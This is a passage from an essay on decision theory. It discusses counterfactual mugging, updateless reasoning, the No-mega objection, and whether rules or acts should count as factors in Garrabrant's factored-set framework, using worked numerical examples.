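Opponents in the same discussion answer that committing and paying are different acts, made with different information. The chance of heads is a half before the toss and zero once the agent has seen the coin land tails. They argue that an agent who is supposed to learn from evidence should not act as though she had never seen the coin. One participant would gladly have agreed to pay if Omega had asked before the toss, but sees no reason to pay when no such agreement was made. On this view, the expected gain of 4,950 is a good reason to become someone who pays if the coin has not yet been tossed, but it does not justify paying after the coin has landed tails.

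Another participant offers a symmetrical version, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega asks for 100 however the coin lands, then pays 10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with 9,900 for certain, and someone who always refuses gets nothing, so the payer is not sacrificing herself for a possibility that did not happen. The argument is still weaker than it looks, because an agent who takes her payment on heads as evidence that she would also have paid on tails has an ordinary evidential reason to pay, even if she updates on the coin, and she has no such reason in Nesov's original case.

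A more serious difficulty for the updateless agent is deciding which earlier probabilities to use. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who gives 10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a rule of paying is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a rule of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so she should commit to paying only if p is below about 0.33. Defenders reply that she has met Omega, which makes No-mega irrelevant. But she learned that by observation, so they need to explain why she may use it and not the fact that the coin landed tails. They could instead say that No-mega was always far less likely than Omega, which may be true but needs an argument. Another participant concedes that an agent whose starting probabilities gave heads no chance would have no reason to pay.

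Both sides can therefore accept the calculation of which rule is best from a given starting point. They disagree about whether an agent who now knows more should still follow that rule. The case for the updateless answer is strongest when the agent knew of such deals beforehand and weakest when Omega takes the agent entirely by surprise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls updateless decision theory elegant but notes that it makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation.

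They also show that the problem doesn't require a superhuman predictor. Alice gets a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then estimates the probability that it is High, and Alice pays him 100 times the square of his estimate. If the card is Low, showing it saves her 25, because Bob's estimate drops from a half to zero. But if Bob knows that she always shows Low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is High, and she pays 100. Always showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 on average, while never showing a card costs her 25. To get the lower average, she has to hide Low cards too and pay 25 each time, even though showing the card would let her pay nothing.

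### Acts or rules as factors

These tests all treated what the agent would do in one particular situation as the choice. The act she finally performs can't be a factor if it responds to an observation, as when the manager calls the crew when she hears the bearing grind, but her rule for responding can be. If the act were the choice in Garrabrant's definition, nobody who reacts to an event could count as observing it.

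Predictions that the agent can see give another reason to use rules. Suppose the predictor fills the second transparent box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box, without specifying what she sees. An agent who takes one box exactly when the second is empty will make every forecast wrong. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* recommends letting accurate predictions depend on the agent's rule rather than her act. The rule always specifies what she would do if she saw a full box.

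*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) simulates ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent sets a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p directly and forecasts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 0.99, the predictor forecasts one box 99 per cent of the time if p = 1 and half the time if p = 0.5. At α = 0.5, p has no effect on the forecast. The simulated agent found the best p at every level of accuracy.

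One drawback of using rules is that a rule covers situations the agent may never have thought about. It is also odd to describe someone standing in front of two full boxes as choosing a rule, when she can only take one box or both. The factored set does not remove this oddity because, like the ordinary problem, it does not show what she still controls at that moment.

### Observation that is nearly exact

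Even with rules as factors, everyday observation may never fully meet the definition, because other people act on what they expect an agent would do, even in situations where she never does it. Suppose the repair firm charges 1 more per night to customers it expects to call about a worn bearing. When the bearing is sound, the manager's bill now depends on her rule for worn ones. Strictly, she no longer observes the wear, even though she has the result.

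It would be absurd for her to act differently because of this. Calling the crew about a worn bearing saves her 64 after the surcharge, and a bearing is worn with probability 0.4, so the expected saving is 0.4 × 64 = 25.6. The neglected surcharge on sound bearings has an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. In Nesov's case, refusing saves an expected 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the neglected expected loss is 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000. Both cases violate the same condition, and because orthogonality either holds or doesn't, it can't distinguish them. An agent also needs to compare the sizes of the effects.

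Garrabrant suggests treating orthogonality as an assumption an agent makes in order to decide, and not always as a fact about the world. Someone who sees a coin land heads may assume that her choice doesn't affect the possibilities in which it landed tails. That may be only approximately true, but an agent who is part of the world she reasons about has to work with approximations. A model that keeps these possibilities and lets the agent tell them apart suits this better than one that deletes them, because a choice can affect a possibility slightly and deletion doesn't allow for that. In practice, she can update as usual and reserve the longer calculation for cases where someone has a stake in predicting her.
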